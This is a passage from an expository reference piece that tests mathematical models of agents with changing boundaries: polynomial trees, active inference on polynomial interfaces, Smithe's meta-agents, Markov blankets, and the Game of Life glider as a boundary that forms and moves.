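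The answer therefore depends largely on what the positions of p represent. If they are physical arrangements, the polynomial for a lungfish and its descendants might include the swim bladder from the start, with no label to distinguish it. If they are functions such as "breathing" and "floating", the author has to think of floating before including it. That is possible with hindsight, and Kauffman and Roli accept mathematical models of organisms that already exist. Such a model can represent how a lung became a swim bladder, but it fails test 4 because the author supplied both. An author could pass the weaker version of test 4 by defining the possible interfaces with a rule, such as a universe that contains every interface up to a given size, but the rule would not specify what any of those interfaces was for.

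## Do polynomial trees let interaction produce a new interface?

Spivak built polynomial trees on a universe of this kind. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* introduced them in February 2026 to address the limit on dynamic organisations, whose boxes never change their polynomials. A cell that gains or loses receptors as it matures therefore doesn't fit in a dynamic organisation. In a polynomial tree, each exchange between a system and its surroundings leads to another interface, which can be an entirely different polynomial.

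### From a universe to a tree

A universe U is a fixed collection of set sizes. Spivak requires it to contain 1 and to be closed under sums and products, so that adding or multiplying sizes from U, as many of them as some size in U, never leads outside it. The finite sizes 0, 1, 2 and so on meet this requirement. The universe polynomial has one position for each size in U, with that many directions:

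u = Σ y^I, with one term for each size I in U.

To specify an interface, one chooses how many positions it has and then how many directions each position has. Substituting u into itself encodes these two choices in that order. The result, written u ◁ u, is a polynomial whose positions are codes for interfaces. The directions at a code are the exchanges possible on that interface, where an exchange is a position together with one of its directions.

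The sizes 1 and 2 alone are not a universe, because 1 + 2 = 3, but they are enough to show the pattern. Substituting y + y^2 into itself gives

(y + y^2) + (y + y^2)^2 = y^4 + 2y^3 + 2y^2 + y,

whose six positions are these codes:

| Number of positions | Directions at each | Interface | Possible exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | y | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | y^2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 2y | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | y + y^2 | 3 |
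| 2 | 2 and 1 | y^2 + y | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 2y^2 | 4 |

The eye's interface is in the fifth row. Its three exchanges are "open, dim", "open, bright" and "shut, tick".

A polynomial tree consists of an interface and, for every exchange possible on that interface, another polynomial tree. One can read this recursive definition as writing down an interface, drawing a branch for each exchange, writing an interface at the end of each branch, and continuing without end. A branch stops only where no exchange is possible, either because a position has no directions or because the interface is the polynomial 0, which has no positions. The simplest trees are constant, with the same polynomial at every node.

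A tree is also the complete behaviour of an ordinary system one level up, whose interface u ◁ u stays fixed even though the cell's interface can change. At each step, this system outputs the code of an interface, receives an exchange and moves to its next state.

### A protocol that changes after login

Spivak's first example is a server that lets a client do more after logging in. The positions are the messages the client can send, and the directions are the server's possible replies. At first the interface is y^2 + 1. The client can try to log in, which succeeds or fails, or quit, which gets no reply. After a successful login, the client can send a query and get back a string of text, write a string and get back a status code, or log out. With only three possible strings and two status codes, the second interface would be 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1.

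| Interface | Client sends | Server replies | Next interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| y^2 + 1 | login | success | 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1 |
| y^2 + 1 | login | failure | y^2 + 1 |
| y^2 + 1 | quit | nothing | none |
| 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1 | query | a string | 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1 |
| 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1 | write | a status code | 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1 |
| 3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1 | log out | nothing | none |

Six rows describe an infinite tree, since a client can fail to log in any number of times.

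Tables like this one are older than polynomial trees. Peter Hancock and Anton Setzer developed nearly the same structure, the interaction system, to describe programming interfaces. *Interaction Systems and Linear Logic, a different games semantics* (2009) gives the example of a stack of data items. A program can always push an item onto the stack, but can pop one off only if the stack isn't empty. According to *Representing Continuous Functions between Greatest Fixed Points of Indexed Containers* (2019), an interaction system with a set I of states is equivalent to a function from I to families of families of elements of I. If the sizes of the families come from U, this function has the form I → (u ◁ u)(I), and unrolling it from a starting state gives a polynomial tree. The new part of the 2026 work therefore seems to be how it connects such interfaces to one another and to dynamic organisations.

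### A stem cell with three receptors

The paper's main biological example is a stem cell that releases a growth factor and has three receptors. If L is the set of concentrations that the cell can release or detect, its interface is Ly^{L^3}. With two concentrations, low and high, this is 2y^8, since the three receptors can detect 2^3 = 8 combinations.

The signals determine what the cell becomes. A high level at the first receptor might turn it into a neuron with a single receptor, whose interface is 2y^2. A high level at the second is a growth signal, which leaves the interface unchanged. A high level at the third might kill the cell, and Spivak represents a dead cell by the polynomial 0. The example doesn't specify what happens when several levels are high or none is, so suppose that death takes priority over becoming a neuron, and that otherwise the cell stays as it is:

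| Signal | Combinations | Next interface |
|---|---|---|
| third receptor high | 4 | 0 |
| third low, first high | 2 | 2y^2 |
| third low, first low | 2 | 2y^8 |

The neuron's part of the tree is constant, so a neuron can never become a stem cell again. The polynomial 2y^8 + 2y^2 would contain both interfaces, but it would allow a neuron to change back into a stem cell.

### Maps between trees

A map from a tree p to a tree q starts with an ordinary map between their first interfaces. Suppose p shows position i, and the map sends i to position j of q. When direction e then arrives at q, the map sends e back to direction d of p. Both trees have now completed an exchange, (i, d) for p and (j, e) for q, so each moves to its next interface. The map must include another map between those two interfaces, and so on along every path.

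For example, a read-only client can log in, send queries and log out, but can't write. With three strings, its interface after login is 3y^3 + 1. Spivak gives a map from this client's tree to the full protocol's tree. The map matches login with login and each query with the same query, and never uses the write command.

A map from the constant tree on y to a tree p describes the complete behaviour of a system with interface p. At each node, it chooses a position and specifies how to continue for every possible direction. In the tree for chess, the positions are White's legal moves and the directions are Black's legal replies, so such a map is a strategy for White that never leaves White without a legal move. A map from p to the constant tree on y describes the system's environment, because it answers every position with a direction. For chess, it is a strategy for Black that never leaves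 Black without a legal reply.

### An organ made of three cells

The parallel product of trees combines the interfaces at the current nodes, and each tree then follows its own branch. Three stem cells side by side have the interface 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 = 8y^512. Spivak uses them to implement an organ whose interface is always Ly^L, or 2y^2 here, which means the organ releases one concentration and receives one signal. A map from the three cells to the organ combines the cells' outputs into one and distributes the organ's signal over the nine receptors.

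Suppose the organ releases whatever level most of its cells release. When it receives a high signal, it sends a high level to the first receptor of every cell that is releasing a low level, and low levels everywhere else. If the cells release high, low and low, the organ releases low. A high signal then turns the second and third cells into neurons. Together the three cells now have the interface

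2y^8 ⊗ 2y^2 ⊗ 2y^2 = 8y^32,

with five receptors in place of nine. The old pattern no longer fits, because it distributes the signal to receptors that have gone. The map between trees must therefore contain a new pattern from 8y^32 to 2y^2, along with one for every other way the first exchange could have turned out.

This is convenient for a modeller, and it shows a structure whose outside stays the same while its parts change. But the death of a cell causes a problem. The following check of the example is original to this reference.

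The parallel product pairs positions, and 0 has none, so 0 ⊗ q = 0 for every q. When one cell dies, the three cells together have no positions, even if the other two are healthy. The map to the organ still exists, because a map from 0 has nothing to specify, but it no longer gives the organ any concentration to release.

No system with at least one state can live on the stem-cell tree. A cell that lived there would need a map from the constant tree on y, and that map must choose a position at every node that any input could lead to. Whatever the cell releases first, its third receptor may receive a high level, which leads to a node with no positions, so no such map exists. This is true even if the organ never sends the lethal signal, because the map must cover every direction on the cell's interface, including those that never arrive.

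Spivak notes the same difficulty for chess, where a strategy that sometimes loses is not a map from the constant tree on y. A footnote repairs it by adding a position for "White loses", with no directions, at every node. The corresponding repair would end the cell's life in 1 instead of 0. A single cell can live on that tree, but 1 halts whatever stands next to it, just as a shut eye with the interface 1 would have frozen the lamp. Ending in y avoids both problems:

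| Dead cell's interface | Can a cell live on the tree? | Three cells after one death | The other two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | have no joint position |
| 1 | yes | 4 | show a last output and halt |
| y | yes | 4y^64 | carry on |

If a dead cell is assigned the interface y, it has the same interface as a shut eye. But the dead cell's tree is constant from then on, while the eye's tree allows the lid to reopen.

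### A network that grows while it learns

Maps between trees specify every future pattern separately, which is impractical for anything that learns. Spivak therefore extends Org, the setting for dynamic organisations, to OrgTr, in which the boxes have trees as interfaces. An arrangement in OrgTr has a set S of states. At each pair of nodes, it assigns every state an interaction pattern and, for each exchange, a next state. If S has one element, these arrangements are the maps between trees. If all the trees are constant and the same rule applies at every node, they are the dynamic organisations of Org. OrgTr also allows the rule to differ from node to node, even when the interfaces stay the same.

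The example for OrgTr is an image generator. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes images and another, the discriminator, judges whether an image is real. In a training method from 2018, the generator starts with small, coarse images and moves to larger ones on a fixed schedule. In Spivak's version, feedback triggers the growth. A generator of 16-pixel images outputs 16 numbers and receives 16 back. These are the gradient, which indicates how the result would respond to a change in each pixel. If the gradient is above some threshold, the generator still has more to learn at this size, so its interface stays the same. If the gradient is below the threshold, the next interface might have 64 pixels. At the largest size, the tree becomes constant.

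Spivak calls this example speculative and has not implemented it. A small gradient is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the generator has got stuck. And only the interface grows. The state set S, which contains the generator's adjustable parameters, is the same at every node. This makes it clear what stays the same when the agent changes, but it also means that S must contain the parameters for the largest images from the beginning, even if the first patterns don't use them.

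The next paper in this line, *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, June 2026), returns to fixed interfaces, so each box keeps one polynomial throughout. It renames Org as PC and studies couplings that adapt, such as springs whose stiffness changes with their length. One arrangement of masses and springs gives a wave equation if the model stores momentum and a heat equation if it stores only positions. The paper doesn't mention polynomial trees in its reference list or its list of open problems.

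### One polynomial for the whole tree

Can a system on a polynomial tree do anything that a system on a single polynomial cannot? The construction below, also original to this reference, suggests not. Take the interface p_n at every node n of a tree and add them all up:

P = Σ p_n, with one summand for each node n.

Suppose a system with state set S has the tree as its interface. Define a new system whose states are pairs (n, s), where n is a node and s is in S. In state (n, s), it shows the position that the original system shows at node n in state s, which is also a position of P, and it accepts the same directions. When a direction arrives, n moves along the matching branch and s changes as in the original system. If the new system starts at the root, its outputs and accepted inputs match the original's at every step. Its interface is always P, and its update rule is fixed even if the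 original rule varied from node to node, because the node is now part of the state.

If a tree repeats itself, one copy of each repeating part is enough. The stem cell that ends in y needs only

2y^8 + 2y^2 + y,

and the login protocol needs (y^2 + 1) + (3y^3 + 3y^2 + 1) = 3y^3 + 4y^2 + 2.

However, the tree may have infinitely many different parts, in which case P has infinitely many positions. For example, the growing system from the previous section has n inputs and adds each input it receives to n. Every node of its tree is finite, so the tree belongs to the universe of finite sizes. An ordinary polynomial with infinitely many terms contains all the system's interfaces, but no finite polynomial does.

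The tree adds a restriction on the order in which interfaces can follow one another. The polynomial 2y^8 + 2y^2 + y alone lets a neuron turn back into a stem cell and a dead cell revive, but the tree excludes both. Trees can also separate cases that look identical at the start. The sum of the constant trees on y^2 and y has the first interface y^2 + y, and so does the constant tree on y^2 + y. In the sum, the eye starts open or shut and must stay that way, whereas in the constant tree on y^2 + y it can open or shut at every step.

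The restriction also applies to connections. If we replace both trees in the login example by their sums, a map of polynomials could send the client's query to the server's "login" and translate "success" and "failure" into two strings. That map is valid by definition but makes no sense as a protocol. A map between the trees can't do this, because the server's node after a successful login doesn't have "login" as a position. Spivak relates the example to session types, which programmers use to check that two programs exchange messages in an agreed order. Such a check rejects faulty programs but doesn't let programs compute anything new, and polynomial trees provide a similar benefit.

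### A polynomial that offers every interface

To answer the complaint that an author has listed the modes in advance, a defender of polynomials might add up every interface in the universe instead of only those in one tree. With only the sizes 1 and 2, the six interfaces in the first table add up to 5y^2 + 5y. With all finite sizes, the sum has infinitely many positions, one for each position of each finite interface. A system on this polynomial can adopt any finite interface at any step, and nobody had to choose which ones to include.

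The drawback is that an outsider can now infer almost nothing about a system from its interface. From the eye's interface, y^2 + y, an outsider could infer that the eye doesn't respond to light while shut. The sum of all finite interfaces rules out only systems with infinite ones, so the stem cell, the login client and a chess player can all share it. Anyone who connects two such systems must also specify what each receives for every pair of positions, including pairs as unrelated as a chess move and the release of growth factor.

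This also shows that the weaker version of test 4, which allows an author to give a rule for generating boundaries, is too easy to pass. "Every finite interface" is such a rule, so a model can pass without representing anything about how a new interface arises. The rule is informative only if it excludes some interfaces. A tree does exclude some, but only because its author decided what to put at each node.

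### Who selects the next branch?

A polynomial tree passes even the strict version of test 1, which requires the polynomial itself to change. The system on P behaves identically but fails the strict version. Because the result depends on how someone writes the behaviour down, the strict version is a poor measure of how much an agent has changed.

The stem cell does badly on test 2, which asks whether the agent's own activity causes the change, because its next interface depends only on the signals it receives, not on what it releases. The definition does allow a system's own output to matter, since each branch belongs to a position and a direction together. In chess, White's options on the next move depend on both White's move and Black's reply. A tree could likewise describe a cell that grows a receptor whenever it has released a high concentration.

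However, the agent can affect its later interfaces only through the positions it shows. Suppose two cells have shown the same positions and received the same signals, but only one is internally "ready" to grow a receptor. The tree gives both the same interface until the ready cell shows a different position. Interaction systems have the same property. *Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) explains that one can always compute the interface's current state from its starting state and the full record of commands and responses, whatever else is happening inside the device.

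Changes from outside must also arrive through the interface. If a surgeon removes one of a person's sensors, the tree has a branch for the cut only if the cut was already a direction the person could receive. So the author of the tree must include a direction for everything that could ever alter the agent's interface.

*REPL's* (scottviteri, 2022), a forum proposal, gives a more symmetrical picture of this kind of control. It compares an agent to a read-evaluate-print loop, the program that reads a user's command, runs it and prints the result. Agent and environment print at the same time, and each output selects the other's next branch in a game tree. The sets of actions and observations stay the same throughout, so both trees are constant in Spivak's terms. The proposal mentions a version for embedded agents only as a possible later post.

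Trees come closer to passing test 3 than a single polynomial does. In the example of the person who picks up a piece of chalk, the person and the chalk can each have a tree, and both trees can branch when the hand closes on the chalk. The person's next interface could gain the chalk's input for the texture of the blackboard, while the chalk's next interface could shrink to y. An input could not move from one box to the other in this way when both polynomials were fixed.

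The handover has three defects as a model of something joining the agent:

- The chalk's height was part of the chalk's state, and the person's state must now keep track of it. The person's state set never changes, so it needs room for the chalk before the person ever touches it.
- The chalk's box stays in the diagram as an empty shell. With the interface y, the shell can't receive any news of when or where the hand opens, so its tree can't branch back to an ordinary piece of chalk at the right moment. It needs at least y^3, with directions for "still held", "released up" and "released down".
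- Nothing links the gain to the loss. The author could just as well give the person the new input and let the chalk keep its own.

A tree can represent a transfer that its author has arranged in both boxes, but the number of boxes stays the same. It stays the same even in division, which Spivak lists among the changes that trees allow. A stem cell's interface could change from 2y^8 to 4y^64, the interface of two stem cells side by side, but the two daughter cells would still share one box.

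No polynomial tree can pass the strict version of test 4, because a tree is defined as the complete collection of its interfaces along every path. A compact rule may generate them, as the rules of chess generate its positions. In the universe of finite sizes, each node also has only finitely many exchanges, so only finitely many interfaces can come next. The exchange selects one of these and affects how the system behaves later, but the tree already contained that interface. To model an organism that gains a prosthetic limb, one of the cases that motivated polynomial trees, a modeler has to include the interface with the limb somewhere below the root, together with every sequence of exchanges that leads to it.

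## Do active inference models on polynomial interfaces let an agent alter its own structure?

A polynomial tree can include an interface with a prosthetic limb, but it doesn't explain why anyone would seek one. Similarly, the blinking eye's table only lists the next state for each input, without explaining why the eye shuts. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, offers such explanations. It holds that an agent has a model that predicts what it will sense. When predictions and sensations disagree, the agent either revises its beliefs or acts to bring its sensations closer to the predictions. In this theory, a goal is a confident prediction, so an animal that needs warmth has a model that gives a high probability to being warm.

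### How a prediction becomes a goal

The agent's generative model consists of a prior, which gives each hidden cause x a probability, and a rule that gives the probability of each signal y for each cause. When a signal arrives, the agent forms a belief q about its cause. The free energy of this belief is

F = E_q[−log p(y|x)] + D(q, prior).

The first term measures how poorly the causes the agent believes in account for the signal, and the second measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. If D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, then F also equals

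D(q, exact belief) − log p(y),

where the exact belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives. Revising q can reduce only the first part of this sum. To reduce the second part, the agent has to receive a different signal, which usually means acting.

Suppose it is either warm or cold, and a sensor reports the right answer with probability 0.8. If the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly, its free energy is −log p(y):

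| Prior probability of warmth | Free energy if the sensor reports "warm" | Free energy if it reports "cold" | Belief in warmth after "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.23 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1 |

An agent with the even prior gains nothing by moving. With a prior of 0.99, a report of cold barely changes the agent's belief, so it has to move somewhere warmer to reduce its free energy much. St. Clere Smithe uses such confident priors to give systems goals, but warns against complete certainty, because an agent that never updates its beliefs would act the same way whatever the actual temperature.

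### Bodies as polynomials

*Polynomial Life*, by St. Clere Smithe, who also wrote *Structured Active Inference*, treats the positions of a polynomial as the possible shapes of a body. The directions at a position are the signals that can reach the body in that shape, and the body acts by changing shape. For instance, a hedgehog that rolls into a ball keeps harm and other signals from reaching its belly.

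Suppose a hedgehog can feel a touch on its back, a touch on its belly or nothing when unrolled, and a touch on its spines or nothing when rolled up. Its polynomial is y^3 + y^2. The 3 + 2 = 5 pairs of a shape and a signal form what St. Clere Smithe calls the sensorium. The hedgehog's generative model predicts elements of the sensorium, so it predicts both the animal's shape and what the animal will feel. The hedgehog acts by sampling a shape from the predictions, then updates its beliefs using its actual shape and the signal it receives. If its model predicts "rolled up, nothing" whenever a fox is near, the hedgehog has a reason to roll up.

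To connect such models to behaviour, St. Clere Smithe defines an active inference doctrine. This is a rule that turns each model on a polynomial into a dynamical system on the same polynomial, and does so consistently when systems combine. The parts of the theory have reached different stages:

| Part of *Polynomial Life* | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| Random systems on polynomial interfaces; active inference doctrines | defined |
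| Models of several parts combine into a model of the whole | stated, without a full proof |
| A standard approximation from neuroscience yields a doctrine | stated, without a full proof |
| Homeostasis and morphogenesis | sketched in words |
| Autopoiesis | a suggestion for later work |

The paper defers the proofs of its main results. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* later supplied detailed proofs for systems that improve their beliefs, and for systems that also adjust the parameters behind their predictions. But it describes these doctrines as "inherently perceptual" and leaves action on polynomial interfaces to future work. Its proofs therefore cover revising beliefs, but not the changes of shape that matter here.

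### Homeostasis, morphogenesis and autopoiesis

Homeostasis is the simplest of the biological sketches. The system senses a vital quantity, such as temperature or blood pH, and can move by changing its configuration. Its prior concentrates on the acceptable range, so reducing free energy keeps the system within it, as with the agent that expects warmth.

A model of morphogenesis, the growth of a body's form, uses several such systems. Each one senses the local concentration of a signalling molecule, and the interaction pattern determines these concentrations from the configurations of all the systems. If each system's prior assigns high probability to the concentrations found at a particular place among its neighbours, the systems move until they form the target arrangement. The modeller has to put this target into the priors. The interaction pattern and the number of systems stay fixed,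 so the body can rearrange its parts but can't add one.

An autopoietic system produces and maintains itself. St. Clere Smithe suggests giving such a system a prior that encodes "maintain my morphology", but notes that this appears self-referential and that the best way to encode it is unclear. One possibility is to include a configuration that represents dissolution and have the system avoid it.

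Dissolution would then need at least one direction, as in the dead cell whose interface is y. A position with no directions, like the closed coin jar, contributes no pairs to the sensorium, so the agent's model could never predict it or compare it with the alternatives. But an agent that avoids a listed configuration is only maintaining itself. A model of self-production would also have to show the system making its own parts.

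### Does having a reason make the change the agent's own?

These models do better than the blinking eye on test 2, which asks whether the agent's own activity causes the change. The hedgehog's shape comes from its own predictions, and with a different prior it could stay unrolled. Its table of next states would not show this, just as the earlier tables did not distinguish an eye that protects itself from a sensor that breaks.

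However, anyone can invent a prior for the broken sensor too. If that prior gives the sensor a 0.99 probability of being shut, then breaking reduces the sensor's free energy. Some proponents of active inference argue that any system with a boundary can be described this way. If they are right, the existence of a prior can't show that a change was the agent's own. St. Clere Smithe reports that the claim is controversial, and hopes to identify a canonical description mathematically.

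An active inference doctrine starts with a model and builds a system that uses it, so changing the prior can change what the system does. In the broken sensor case, an observer instead starts with the behaviour and finds a prior that fits it. Test 2 therefore requires evidence that the model is part of the mechanism.

The hedgehog also meets test 6 for the shapes in its polynomial, because its model represents them and helps select among them. It can't meet the test for a shape outside the polynomial. Its model may include any hidden causes, so it could have beliefs about winged animals. But the model's predictions are about the five pairs in the sensorium, none of which involves the hedgehog having wings, so it couldn't predict what having wings would feel like or choose to have them.

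### An agent as the controller of its model

Smithe opens *Structured Active Inference* by asking how to model an agent that gets on a bicycle. In the answer, unlike in *Polynomial Life*, the polynomial p is the interface of the agent's generative model. The model outputs predicted observations and accepts actions, so p's positions are observations and its directions are actions.

Suppose a cyclist can walk or mount when on foot, and can pedal, brake or dismount when riding. The model's interface is then p = y^2 + y^3. The agent also needs a controller, which supplies an action for whatever the model predicts. The controller's interface is [p, y]. Its positions are the maps from p to y, which are rules for choosing an action, and its directions are the observations. The cyclist has 2 × 3 = 6 rules and two observations (on foot and riding), so the controller's interface is 6y^2.

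Smithe defines an agent as a generative model on p together with a controller on [p, y]. If the model's states form a set S, the controller's states are the probability distributions over S, which represent the agent's beliefs. The controller's output is its policy, and its update performs inference. Together the model and the controller form a closed system, which the agent can run forward to predict the results of its actions, though the real environment may behave differently.

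With this approach, one can check a plan before carrying it out. For someone on foot, "mount, pedal, dismount" is valid but "walk, pedal" is not. But the polynomial included the bicycle from the start. The controller's interface doesn't vary with the observation either, because [p, y] always has the form By^A, where B is the set of rules and A is the set of observations. The part of the agent that makes the choices is therefore an ordinary Moore machine, however much the available actions vary.

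### Meta-agents

Smithe also proposes meta-agents, which would use active inference to change their own internal or external structure. The proposal treats whole models as things an agent can observe and act on. A model consists of an interface p, a set S of states and a rule ϑ for updating them. A change of structure from one model to another consists of a map between their interfaces and a compatible map between their states. The meta-agent's interface is

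Σ p(1) y^{C(p, S, ϑ)}, with one term for each model (p, S, ϑ),

where C(p, S, ϑ) is the set of all changes of structure that start from that model. Each position specifies a model and an observation on its interface, and each direction is a change the agent could make. A plan is then a sequence of changes, which Smithe says would include expanding and reducing the model. By minimising free energy, such an agent might look for the structure that best explains its observations.

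The general definition of an agent also applies to this interface, so Smithe has in effect defined what a meta-agent would be. But the paper gives no generative model or controller for the interface, no worked example, and no theorem about how a meta-agent would behave. Smithe calls the paper an announcement of work in progress and promises a full exposition, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

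The following two checks of the proposal are original to this reference. The first concerns which changes a meta-agent could make. Suppose an agent without a hand sees a cup on a table and can only wait. Its model has one state, one observation and one action. With a hand, it could raise or lower the cup. Its model would then have two states, "raised" and "lowered", and each action would lead to the matching state. To gain the hand, the agent would need a change of structure from the old model to the new one. The backward part of the map between interfaces must translate both new actions into "wait", the only old action. Compatibility then requires raising and lowering to have the same result, because waiting has only one. Raising and lowering lead to different states, so no such change exists.

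The reverse change does exist. It merges the two states into one and translates "wait" into either of the new actions. So under this definition, the agent can lose the hand but can't gain it. A model can still expand, but the expansion may not be able to include an action whose effects differ from those of every old action. A looser definition of compatibility might fix this, but it would also have to specify what the agent carries over from its old model.

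The other check is whether a meta-agent could change its own interface. There are too many possible models to form a set, so they must be restricted to some universe. If every interface in that universe is finite, there are still infinitely many of them, and the meta-agent's own interface has infinitely many positions, so the meta-agent can't choose it.

A larger universe doesn't help. Let T be the number of positions of the meta-agent's interface, and suppose T belongs to a universe that contains 2 and is closed under products in Spivak's sense. The universe then contains 2^T, the product of T copies of 2. An interface with 2^T positions would contribute at least 2^T positions to the meta-agent's interface, so T would be at least 2^T, which is impossible. A meta-agent of this kind can restructure an agent it manages, but its own interface is never among those it can choose.

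A meta-agent could pass test 6 for the agent it manages, because it would represent that agent's structure and choose changes to it. It could not pass the test for its own interface without another meta-agent above it, which would have the same limitation.

### Models that grow

Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer* (2024) records Smithe, Spivak and Sophie Libkind as participants in a September 2024 workshop. The next month, in *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer*, Libkind (2024) announced a polynomial functor account of active inference as the main conceptual result. Polynomial trees followed in 2026 and might provide the changing interfaces that a meta-agent needs, but Spivak's examples don't include an agent that uses inference to select a branch.

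Outside the polynomial literature, some active inference agents change the structure of their models while running. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), an agent adds a component to its model when its observations become too improbable under the existing components, but not when it returns to a setting it has seen before. The agent's own failure to predict triggers the growth, which counts in its favour on test 2. Test 6 requires an agent to represent the larger model and compare it with the present one, but this agent need not do either, because a fixed threshold determines when it adds a component.

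*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) describes a model that starts with unused "reserve" slots for contexts it has yet to meet. The design fixes the number of slots, which limits how complex the model can become, but doesn't specify what each context will be. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the broader criticism that in many accounts the generative model seems to be in place already, and learning only updates parameters within a pre-established state space. The growing models partly answer this criticism, but they change how an agent explains its observations, not what it can sense or do.

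### Can a polynomial replace a Markov blanket?

Writers on active inference usually describe an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the agent's internal states independent of the external states. Smithe (2021), in *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, wrote that polynomials were sufficient to make this idea precise and clear up much of the confusion about it. *Compositional Active Inference II* makes the more modest claim that a polynomial plays a formal role "akin to" that of the informal Markov blanket. By 2024, Smithe was describing the interface as a generalisation of the blanket.

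A modeler stipulates a polynomial interface, deciding in advance which states belong to the agent and which signals can cross its boundary. A Markov blanket is a statistical property that a set of variables may or may not have, so researchers can search for blankets in data, as in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). The polynomial also specifies how signals vary with the agent's configuration, which a Markov blanket's independence condition alone does not.

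An interface can provide a Markov blanket between two systems if they start out independent, have separate sources of randomness and affect each other only through the interface. The blanket must include the history of what crossed the interface. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random, an eye sees the flash, and then the lamp goes dark and the eye shuts. Both retain a record of the colour. An observer who knows only that the lamp is now dark and the eye shut could still infer the lamp's record from the eye's, so the two records are not independent. If the observer knows everything that crossed the interface, including the flash, neither record gives any further information about the other.

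*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about blankets themselves. It first defines a boundary using the long-run distribution of states, then concludes that the proper definition uses whole paths over a period of time. It adds that a blanket over paths often implies one over states, but the lamp and the eye show that this is not always true.

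*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes how several agents can form a collective agent. The states through which the members sense and influence one another become internal to the collective, and the states that face the outside world form its Markov blanket. But the construction requires each member to have a Markov blanket already, and the modeller chooses which agents to group.

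## Can a boundary form and move in a model that does not start with one?

Test 5 requires the dynamics to produce the boundary, so agents that start with Markov blankets can't be used for it. A suitable model has basic parts that are too simple to be agents. One example is John Conway's Game of Life, where patterns on a grid of cells can hold together and travel.

### A glider on a grid of fixed cells

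Niu and Spivak set the Game of Life as an exercise in their textbook. Each cell of an infinite square grid is live or dead, and all cells update at once:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell dies or stays dead.

A cell outputs its own state and receives the states of its eight neighbours, which have 2^8 = 256 combinations. Its interface is therefore 2y^256. A single interaction pattern sends each cell its neighbours' states and closes the system. The interfaces and connections never change.

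The glider is a pattern of five live cells. On an otherwise empty grid it develops like this (■ is live, □ is dead):

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| Row 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| Row 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| Row 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further right and one further down. No cell stays live for the whole cycle, and after eight steps all five of the original live cells are dead. *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) notes that gliders arise naturally from small random selections of live cells, so the grid does not have to start with one.

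We can draw the glider's edge around its live cells and every dead cell that touches one. The glider then always occupies 22 cells, five live and 17 dead. Between the start and step 4, eight of these cells leave the glider and eight others join it. For example, the top live cell at the start is one of the glider's dead cells for the next four steps and lies outside the glider from step 5. That cell's interface is 2y^256 throughout, and it receives signals from the same eight neighbours.

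So the polynomial formalism allows a boundary that moves. The glider does fairly well on the tests that a single polynomial fails. Cells pass from the environment to the glider and back, and the rules for cells do not mention gliders. Given a definition of a glider, the dynamics determine whether and where one exists, as the weaker version of test 5 requires. The glider fails test 6 because it represents nothing. But the boundary is a pattern that an observer picks out across many boxes. The model does not specify gliders, and none of its polynomials is the glider's interface.

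### Does the glider maintain its own edge?

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, has argued since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) that the glider's edge is less arbitrary than a line an observer could draw around any 22 cells, because the glider produces its edge. Beer relies on Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, which sets two conditions. A system's processes must form a closed network, in which they keep one another going. The network must also generate and maintain a spatial boundary that helps the processes continue.

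Beer concluded that the glider, the block (a motionless two-by-two square) and the blinker (a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical) all meet both conditions. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) suggests extending this conclusion to every pattern that stays still, repeats or travels, but offers no formal proof.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) describes the glider's whole network of processes. A process is a rule that turns the contents of a three-by-three patch into the next state of its central cell, by bringing the cell to life, killing it, or keeping it live or dead. One process links to another when its result helps determine whether the other can happen next. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes,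 32 receive links but send none, so they are not part of the closed loop. They correspond to "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves.

Beer and colleagues used this network to derive the conditions under which a glider survives. Whether it survives the next step depends on 78 cells: its own 22, the 24 that surround them, and 32 more around those. The outer 32 matter because they affect the next states of cells the glider is about to move into. Of the 2^78 possible arrangements, about 1.44 × 10^17 have a glider at the centre, and the glider lasts another step in only 1.83 × 10^14 of those. If all surroundings were equally likely, it would survive about one time in 786.

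Those odds support an objection in *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) that the glider's boundary, unlike a cell wall, cannot contain the pattern or protect it from disruption. The glider's margin is a set of cells that must be dead for the pattern to continue, and one stray live cell can destroy it. In Varela's original simulation, which also runs on a grid, particles instead bond into a chain that eventually closes around a catalyst.

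The two sides disagree about how much a boundary must do. The glider regenerates its margin at every step, and its processes depend on that margin. But if a boundary must also keep out disturbances, the glider hardly has one. The weaker definition is enough for test 5, which concerns where a boundary comes from, not how well it works.

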